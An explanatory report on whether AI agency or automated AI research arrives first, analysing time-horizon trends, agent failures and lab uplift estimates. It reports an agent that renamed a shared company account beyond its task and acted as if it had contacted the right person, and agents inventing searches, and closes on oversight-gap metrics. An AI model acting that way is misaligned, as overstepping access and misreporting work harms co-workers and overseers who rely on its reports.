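In the same autumn, teams of agents kept up mathematical work for much longer than three days. To *formalise* a proof is to rewrite it in a language so exact that a program can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents had completed it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff, at an average of more than 600 pages a day. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) could report a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about a ninth of the time the first had taken. (The first version was already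 public by then, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.)

Agents struggle to run a shop, but they could do this for weeks partly because the goal was fixed. A theorem stays the same, whereas customers can lose interest in a product. The agents could also divide the work into thousands of smaller statements. The checker accepted or rejected each proof at once, so a mistake could not go unnoticed and undermine the proofs built on it. A failed attempt wasted only computing time. Accepted statements stay proved, so the growing collection of proofs served as a reliable memory.

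Some long-range planning remained, because somebody had to decide how to divide the proof and in what order to tackle the parts. Definitions also needed care, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a statement that isn't quite what mathematicians meant. People could help with these decisions in both projects.

The formalisations are strong evidence that AI can sustain very large projects if a program can verify each piece, which is one part of the checkability argument. They are weak evidence that the same agents could run a business for 24 days. AI research resembles both tasks. A training run ends with a number that can be used to judge it, much as a program can check a proof, but the results of a decision to spend six months on one line of research appear much later, as they do when a shopkeeper orders the wrong stock.

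### From first slip to final damage

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" in a simulated company, then waited in vain for a reply, shows what can go wrong without such a checker. Wang and colleagues traced the whole failure to the renaming, when the agent could have searched the company's directory for Turner. The task did not authorise the agent to change this record, which was in a system the whole company used. After writing to the wrong colleague, the agent proceeded as if it had asked Turner, and it did not act on two observations that contained evidence of the mistake. When the run ended, it had not copied the code or started the required server, and its account still had the wrong name. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have repaired the damage, because the false name would have stayed in the company's system.

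The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, so the run was long in steps but not in time. The task was not very difficult, since a person could have found the right colleague and asked the question in a few minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the harm.

Difficulty, number of steps and running time do not always rise together in other tests either. A year of Vending-Bench takes thousands of messages, most of which involve simple decisions. An optimisation problem may take an expert eight hours of hard thought but require few commands. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days by the clock the first time and 30 hours the second, although the theorem was no easier. METR's time horizon measures difficulty, so a long horizon does not guarantee that an agent can run for a long time or take many steps without going wrong.

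Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. The most common origin of failure, in 42% of the runs, was an agent making a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, the failure began when an agent made something up, such as a search it had never carried out. The failure typically became visible only after another two thirds of the run.

An agent or a checking tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs. The agents responded in about a third of those, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the original error. They typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule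 for stopping, so the agents would probably have made the same error again.

Wang and colleagues have not yet checked how well people agree with the AI model's labels. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are well behind current ones. Some failures were not the agents' fault. In one group of 58 failed runs, 26 ended when a content filter blocked a request. In nearly all of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

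### Why errors don't simply multiply

A common calculation treats a long task as a chain that breaks at the first error. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps is

P = pⁿ

By this formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail almost two thirds of its 100-step tasks (p = 0.99, n = 100, P ≈ 0.37). Its chance of getting through a short, 3,000-message year on Vending-Bench would be less than one in a trillion. Even at 99.9% per step, the chance would be only 5%. Yet many current models finish the year with a healthy profit.

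The main reason is probably that most errors are not fatal. An agent that orders too many crisps loses a few dollars and can order fewer next time. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting harm. The formula then becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, an agent that repairs none of its errors succeeds 37% of the time, one that repairs half of them succeeds 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine tenths succeeds 90% of the time. Repairing nine errors out of ten therefore raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many errors. The proof checker had a similar effect in the formalisation projects, because it caught false steps before anyone could build on them.

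Real errors can also be worse than the simple formula implies, because they are not independent. Once an agent writes a false belief into its notes, every later step that relies on those notes is likely to go wrong. Wang and colleagues found that agents kept and reused the error in 74 of the 95 runs. A few early decisions can therefore matter more than hundreds of later ones, so an agent's average reliability per step poorly predicts whether it will finish.

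Nobody can estimate r from these failed runs, because even an agent that recovers from most of its errors would appear here only when it failed. A better test would introduce the same error into many runs and count how often the agents correct it.

Some evidence suggests that training can improve recovery, as Kokotajlo expected. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 2,852 long runs by a stronger model. The runs averaged 53 turns and included finding faults, changing plans and checking results. The smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of shorter technical jobs, rose by 14.2%, and it improved on all 11 other tests, including one of workplace automation. Because the training runs contained much besides error correction, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better recovery.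 Each practice task also came with a program that could score the result, and no such program exists for a shop's decisions about next spring.

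## Comparing the two trends on one scale

Hours of human work can, at least in principle, put tasks on one scale even when one is scored by a vending machine's bank balance and another by how much a program speeds up. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks from different fields. The best models had horizons near or above an hour on coding and reasoning tasks, but only about two minutes on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen. The horizons differed much less in growth rate than in length, and their median doubling time was about four months.

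No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on METR's 2025 figures. The best software horizon has since reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, but nobody seems to have published a current horizon for computer use.

The closest newer evidence is about office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models: when a task took a person ten times as long, the chance of an acceptable answer fell by about 6.6 percentage points. The doubling time for task length was 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's because length had so little effect on success. Doubling a task's length lowers the chance of an acceptable answer by only about two percentage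 points, and models were gaining eight to ten points a year, so they could make up the loss in two to three months.

Equal doubling times in two fields needn't mean equally fast progress. In about half of the job families that Mertens and colleagues studied, task length had no clear effect on success, so a time horizon means little there. METR found a similar problem with questions about videos, where the time humans took was a poor guide to which ones AI would get right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR's kind of curve to mathematical puzzles, warns that the resulting horizons depend on which tasks and people are chosen.

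### Turning a gap in level into a gap in time

If two horizons double at the same rate, the distance between them is a delay. Let h₁ be the longer horizon, h₂ the shorter one and d the doubling time in months. After t months the shorter horizon has grown to h₂ · 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to h₁ and solving for t gives

lag = d · log₂(h₁/h₂)

A 60-minute horizon in software is 30 times as long as a two-minute horizon in computer use, a difference of 4.9 doublings. Computer use therefore lags by about 20 months if both horizons double every four months, and by 34 months if they double every seven. The lag stays constant while both grow at the same rate, but the gap in hours widens. When computer use reaches 60 minutes, software will be at 30 hours.

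Catching up with a leader that is still improving takes much longer than reaching its old level. If the time horizon for computer use doubled every three months and the one for software every four, computer use would reach software's starting level of 60 minutes in about 15 months. With an initial gap of 4.9 doublings, it would take 4.9/(1/3 − 1/4), or about 59 months, to catch up with software.

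### How the trailing trend can finish first

The two capabilities may not need the same horizon. Replacing a laboratory's researchers might take the ability to do projects as long as a working year, while an agent that can handle a working week might already count as competent. The time needed to get from a horizon h to a threshold H is

T = d · log₂(H/h)

Suppose automated research needs a horizon of 2,000 hours and long-horizon agency needs 40. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses these figures for a working year and a working week when it extends METR's trend, but nobody has shown that either is the right threshold. Research starts from METR's 27 hours. Agency starts from an assumed one hour, since nobody has measured a horizon for open-ended work. If both double every 3.6 months, research needs 6.2 doublings and takes about 22 months, while agency needs 5.3 and takes about 19. Agency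 would arrive first, even though the research horizon stays 27 times as long.

The table changes one part of this example at a time. A horizon of 167 hours is about a working month.

| Assumption | Research arrives after | Agency arrives after | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 22 months | 19 months | Agency, by 3 months |
| Research needs only 167 hours | 9 months | 19 months | Research, by 10 months |
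| Research needs 2,000 hours at 80% success | 30 months | 19 months | Agency, by 10 months |
| Agency needs 167 hours | 22 months | 27 months | Research, by 4 months |
| Agency is now at 15 minutes | 22 months | 26 months | Research, by 4 months |
| Agency is now at 4 hours | 22 months | 12 months | Agency, by 10 months |
| Agency doubles every 7 months | 22 months | 37 months | Research, by 15 months |
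| Both need 2,000 hours | 22 months | 39 months | Research, by 17 months |

The row for 80% success assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which adds two doublings. The true ratio is uncertain. METR fits both horizons with a single two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement.

As long as both horizons double at the same rate, that rate affects the dates but not the order. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Across that interval, research arrives in 22 to 33 months and agency in 19 to 28, with agency first at any given doubling time.

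The order depends on the factor by which each horizon must grow. The research horizon must grow 74-fold in the starting example, so agency comes first only if its present horizon is more than 40/74 of an hour, or about 32 minutes. Extending the 2025 computer-use figure at one doubling every four months gives about 38 minutes in December 2026. That is too close to the 32-minute threshold to settle which comes first, even if computer use were a good stand-in for agency.

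The two-minute figure may reflect poor tools more than poor planning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that agents naturally work in text, but computer use makes them work through pixels and clicks. An agent that orders stock by email can run a shop without using a mouse, while one that uses a mouse perfectly might still forget what it had ordered. If a supplier replaced its website with a text interface for agents, the first agent's results could improve suddenly, in a way that a doubling time would not have predicted.

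### Uncertain human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion about AI progress. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed. In a separate test, engineers who maintained METR's own code solved problems in it 5 to 18 times as fast as the recruits.

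That last finding could add 8 to 15 months to the forecast. If the 27 hours shrank by a factor of 5 to 18 when measured against people who know a project well, research would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, at 3.6 months each, to reach the same threshold. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert.

A common reply to Witkin is that the errors affect every task in the same way, so the horizons may be wrong but their growth rate is right. One reader commented that the exact values hardly matter if growth is exponential. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for 1,000-minute tasks. Growth from one minute to 1,000 minutes, which looks like about ten doublings, would then be only about 6.6, and a doubling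 time of four months would become about six months.

ErnestScribbler tested part of this objection in a reanalysis published in November 2026, which found METR's doubling times much more dependable than its horizons. METR treats its human times as exact, whereas ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the tasks that no person had completed. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

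The order in the table also depends on the horizons, so reliable doubling times alone don't determine it. If the possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3 affected only one horizon, it would amount to 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. That is longer than agency's lead in the starting example. The error would cancel out if it affected both horizons equally.

The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks are longer than it estimated, and horizons have grown faster than it reports. Witkin suspects the opposite error. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

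### Unequal doublings

Even with perfect human times, one doubling could be much harder than the next. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two models,

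log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the AI's ability and β sets how strongly difficulty matters. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect uses a straight line for f, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

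The function was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. One possible reason is that METR's recruits, in recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

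The gap between computer use and coding in 2025 lay mostly in this range. Of the 4.9 doublings between 2 and 60 minutes, 3.9 come before 30 minutes. If computer-use tasks followed the same pattern and those 3.9 doublings took no time, the lag would shrink from 20 months to about four. That is an extreme case, since the curve isn't completely flat and Nguyen and Fithian studied only METR's software tasks. Still, 20 months looks more like an upper estimate than a central one, provided computer use improves as fast as coding.

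At the other end of the scale, almost no data supports the forecast for research. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line must continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the old suite's limit. In the example, the research horizon has to rise from 27 hours to 2,000, and nearly all of that range is beyond the limit. Data can be thin even within the tested range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which that year's best models were advancing. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

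### Tasks chosen because a program can score them

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR itself had listed five ways they differ from most real work: a program scores them, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom do much harm, and little changes unless the agent changes it. A shopkeeper has none of these advantages, so the horizon on such tasks is a poor starting point for agency, and the example uses a guess instead of METR's 27 hours.

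METR also scored its original tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, but it is now old, covering only models released by early 2025, and a low success rate at one time doesn't show that progress is slow. Another reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict how far the trend will extend to other work. Some early critics expected no exponential trend outside software, and they were probably wrong, given METR's results on nine benchmarks. But results on existing benchmarks can't show whether the same growth extends to work that is hard to score.

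The same problem affects forecasts of research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay automated AI research by 18 months in the example and put agency well ahead. But Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

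### Acceleration in checkable fields

The example's weakest assumption may be that both horizons double every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, including METR's time horizon. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the later ones, mainly over the following six months.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit the data best overall (with the time horizon on a logarithmic scale), one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning with automatic scores, and Epoch AI warns that progress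 on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. An acceleration would also have been hard to detect, because there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A program can score WeirdML too, so ease of checking doesn't by itself explain the difference. The result suggests that faster progress may depend on how closely a task resembles what companies train for, and few companies can give a model extensive training in running a real shop for years at a time.

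METR's 2025 comparison found similar growth in computer use and software, which shows that progress can be fast outside coding. But on OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, a script checks the result, so it is still unclear whether progress is fast where nobody can score the work quickly. If the acceleration did not extend to open-ended work and agency still doubled every seven months, research would arrive 15 months before agency in the example.

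The fast trend could also end. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that doubling times would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figure of 3.6 months does not show this slowdown yet, although the tasks have changed, so the comparison with earlier rates is imperfect. If the slowdown affected only research, research would take 43 months to reach 2,000 hours, and agency would arrive two years earlier.

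## Measurements of AI research inside the laboratories

Time horizons measure what agents can do in tests, but not whether a company with better agents also gets better models sooner. In the autumn of 2026, METR and OpenAI published evidence on this from two laboratories where people choose the research and agents do a growing share of the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic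 let it use AI models for free. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which readers can easily miss in news stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

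Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

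Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The newest internal models make that hard to believe, but it is still possible that there was both a jump and a lasting speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well.

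METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so the comparison would understate how fast it progressed.

Anthropic's slower progress before late 2025 also has a possible explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that has run since that year, discussed METR's finding in November. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody claimed that coding agents caused OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic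 may have made the same change in training a year later.

This explanation fits late 2025, a period in which METR also thinks factors other than AI played a large part, but it conflicts with METR's view of the present. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is now responsible for about 80% of it. A single change in training methods should produce a new, steady pace. If AI help is the cause and keeps improving, the pace should rise further unless research gets harder just as quickly. Another year of scores would therefore do more to distinguish the two explanations than a new analysis of the existing scores.

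In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks the public now has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The guess of 80% is especially hard to check because the reasons for it were redacted.

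In August, Anthropic announced that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document also gave a central estimate just below 2, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

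### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated their speedup in three steps.

She began with computing power for training. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of that computing power and of the efficiency of the training methods. Computing power is not growing faster than before, and better methods must therefore account for the whole acceleration. Suppose that methods used to supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, and that effective compute now grows m times as fast. Methods must then be improving

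a = 1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. If m is 2, then a is 3 when methods supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 when they supplied two thirds. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her next step concerns experiments. AI does not give researchers more chips to test their ideas on. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

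a = L^½ · C^½

L is the factor by which AI multiplies the researchers' working speed, and C is any extra growth in computing power for experiments. If C stays at 1, then L = a², so making methods improve two to three times as fast requires an L of 4 to 9. For a doubling of overall progress, Redwood Research estimates an L of about 5 and the AI Futures Model gives about 8, both within this range.

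Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, Anthropic's growing staff and computing power roughly made up for this. At double the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the human staff grows no faster than before. AI has to make up the difference, and its contribution must increase each month to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

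The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row after the first leaves out the final step to make the effect of the other assumptions easier to see.

| Assumptions | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| All of Cotra's assumptions | About 10 |
| Ideas don't get harder to find | 4 to 9 |
| Better methods were the only source of past progress | 4 |
| Experiments need no computing power | 2 to 3 |
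| Labour has a weight of 55% and computing power 45% | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's lower estimate | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast, the top of METR's range | 16 to 25 |

The starting estimate affects the uplift more than any of the economic assumptions do. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an uplift of about 2 to 25. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7, which counts only the acceleration due to AI, gives roughly 4 to 6.

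An uplift of 10 usually speeds up research more than replacing each researcher with a team of ten would, because team members have to divide up the work and explain it to one another. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same effect however many people it hired.

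She also finds that her result agrees surprisingly well with estimates by Anthropic's staff. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, their estimates of the speed-up from the most capable internal model averaged about 12 times. This agreement is weak support for her result, because the staff voted with emoji and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### OpenAI's figures

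OpenAI has not had a similar outside assessment, but it has published more detail about what its agents do. In September it reported that agents in its research organisation worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this doesn't make research three times faster, because the figure counts running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the figure as one that spends them making a discovery. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than its measures of activity.

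The November figures are more useful because they include success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these rates by how long OpenAI estimated each task would take a person. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, compared with 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. People intervened in at most 65% of these longer tasks in October, since that figure also includes outright failures.

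A success rate of 46% is close to the 50% that METR uses to define its time horizon, so the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is probably around two to four hours. METR measured 27 hours on tasks that a program can score. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR chose its tasks and timed people doing them, while OpenAI's researchers chose what to give their agents and the company only estimated how long a person would need.

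The growth rate is closer to METR's. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. In March, the odds of success halved when task length doubled. If that relation still held in October, the doubling time was about four months. However, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

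Success also varied widely by kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. This counts against a simple version of the checkability argument, since code is among the easiest kinds of work to test. But the tasks may also have differed in length and difficulty, and the argument is about what companies can train AI to do, so it allows for some coding tasks to be hard.

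OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, and output is proportional to headcount, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Output usually grows more slowly than headcount, so the equivalent increase in working speed would be smaller. Even 1.7 is far below Cotra's figure of 10 for Anthropic. The difference may be partly because the question was hypothetical and researchers may dislike the idea of giving up colleagues.

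### Surveys and merged code

People are generally poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small and the questions were crude, so METR thought the answers provided little evidence about risk.

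METR tried to do better in its own survey, run between February and April 2026, by separating speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour a data display that would have taken a week by hand, but this adds little value if the project didn't need the display. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Their median estimate of the gain from AI was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

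Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Few of them would have had access to the unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers use.

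Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports altogether by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared code base.) Suppose that a researcher used to spend a share β of their time on coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that code output has grown by a factor M. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the researcher's total output then grows by

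U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift U is about 2.8. Kwa set the share β at 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer when he asked people. If the true share were 0.3, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 0.7 it would be 4.3.

A Cobb-Douglas model assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, but Kwa found that changing this assumption has little effect on the estimated uplift when code output has grown eightfold. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and discussion, researchers will spend less of their time coding. AI would then have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time they saved would still raise the uplift to 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so they need only about four times the output per hour to produce eight times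 as much code, and the uplift is 3.07. If AI helps less with important code, as is likely, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers may produce code they don't need because it takes so little effort. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this reduces Kwa's estimate to about 2. But that estimate is too low, because he assumed that AI doesn't help with work other than coding. His central figure is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

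Kwa's estimate and Cotra's differ partly because his applies to the spring and hers to October. Anthropic's code output grew from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, so his method would probably give a higher figure for October. The first two steps of Cotra's calculation, run backwards, imply that an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling its pace.

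Kwa and Cotra differ about how much uplift is needed to double the pace of progress. Kwa thinks 3.5 would probably be enough, because he applies Redwood Research's weights of 55% for labour and 45% for computing power directly to overall progress. Cotra gets a higher figure mainly because she treats computing power for training separately and then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. On her assumptions, an uplift of 3.5 would make progress only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. If researchers turned out to be working about four times as fast, Kwa could accept METR's estimate of a doubling, while Cotra would have reason to think it too high.

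### People still steer the agents

All this evidence comes from laboratories where people direct the research. OpenAI's staff also decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as calling humans "still central to AI development". METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

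At these two companies, partial automation of research has come before independent agency. Research has sped up considerably even though agents fail or need help on most tasks that would take a person more than half a working day. This supports the part of the checkability argument in which people supply what agents lack, but it doesn't show that full automation will also come first.

How much work is left for people depends on which uplift estimate is right. By Amdahl's law, the work that only people can do takes up at most 10% of the original time if the uplift is 10, and at most 40% if it is 2.5. In the first case, the remaining work might be mostly choosing problems and judging results, while in the second it could still include a good deal of routine work.

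Agents may also be more independent than their success rates show. Researchers often correct an agent's mistake as soon as they see it, though the agent might have found it an hour later. To measure how often agents recover on their own, a company would have to not intervene in some randomly chosen tasks, even when they seemed to be going wrong. That would waste some computing power, but studies of failed runs can't measure the recovery rate.

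Agents appear to need less and less detailed direction. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. If vague instructions are becoming less of an obstacle this quickly, the period in which research is fast but agents still depend on people could be short. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

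None of these measurements covers open-ended work outside research. If agents at Anthropic or OpenAI became able to run a business for a year, neither AECI nor the success rate on research tasks would show it. The companies' data can therefore measure progress in research automation, but not its lead over long-horizon agency.

### Measures that would show people leaving the process

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some resemble the evidence that already exists, such as tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys and experiments that compare people with and without AI. Others concern the organisation as a whole:

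- how researchers divide their time
- how many researchers the company employs
- how it distributes its computing power
- how much of its research spending goes to capital, such as computing, and how much to labour
- how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions
- what its AI systems have permission to do
- how often AI systems subvert the research process
- how many errors people later discover in work that had passed review.

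AI's part in high-stakes decisions is probably the most informative of these measures for judging which capability arrives first. A company could automate nearly all its coding and still have people decide when to start a large training run or abandon a line of research. If AI began to make those decisions and research continued at the same pace, that would be evidence that AI could do more than carry out instructions. The agents' permissions would show whether people had also stopped approving their actions. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in important decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work.

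They call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the *oversight gap*. Automation can widen it by producing more work than people have time to check, or by leaving researchers without the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. It can also narrow it, because agents leave extensive records and other AI systems can monitor the agents all day. Measurements of research speed alone can't show which effect is stronger.

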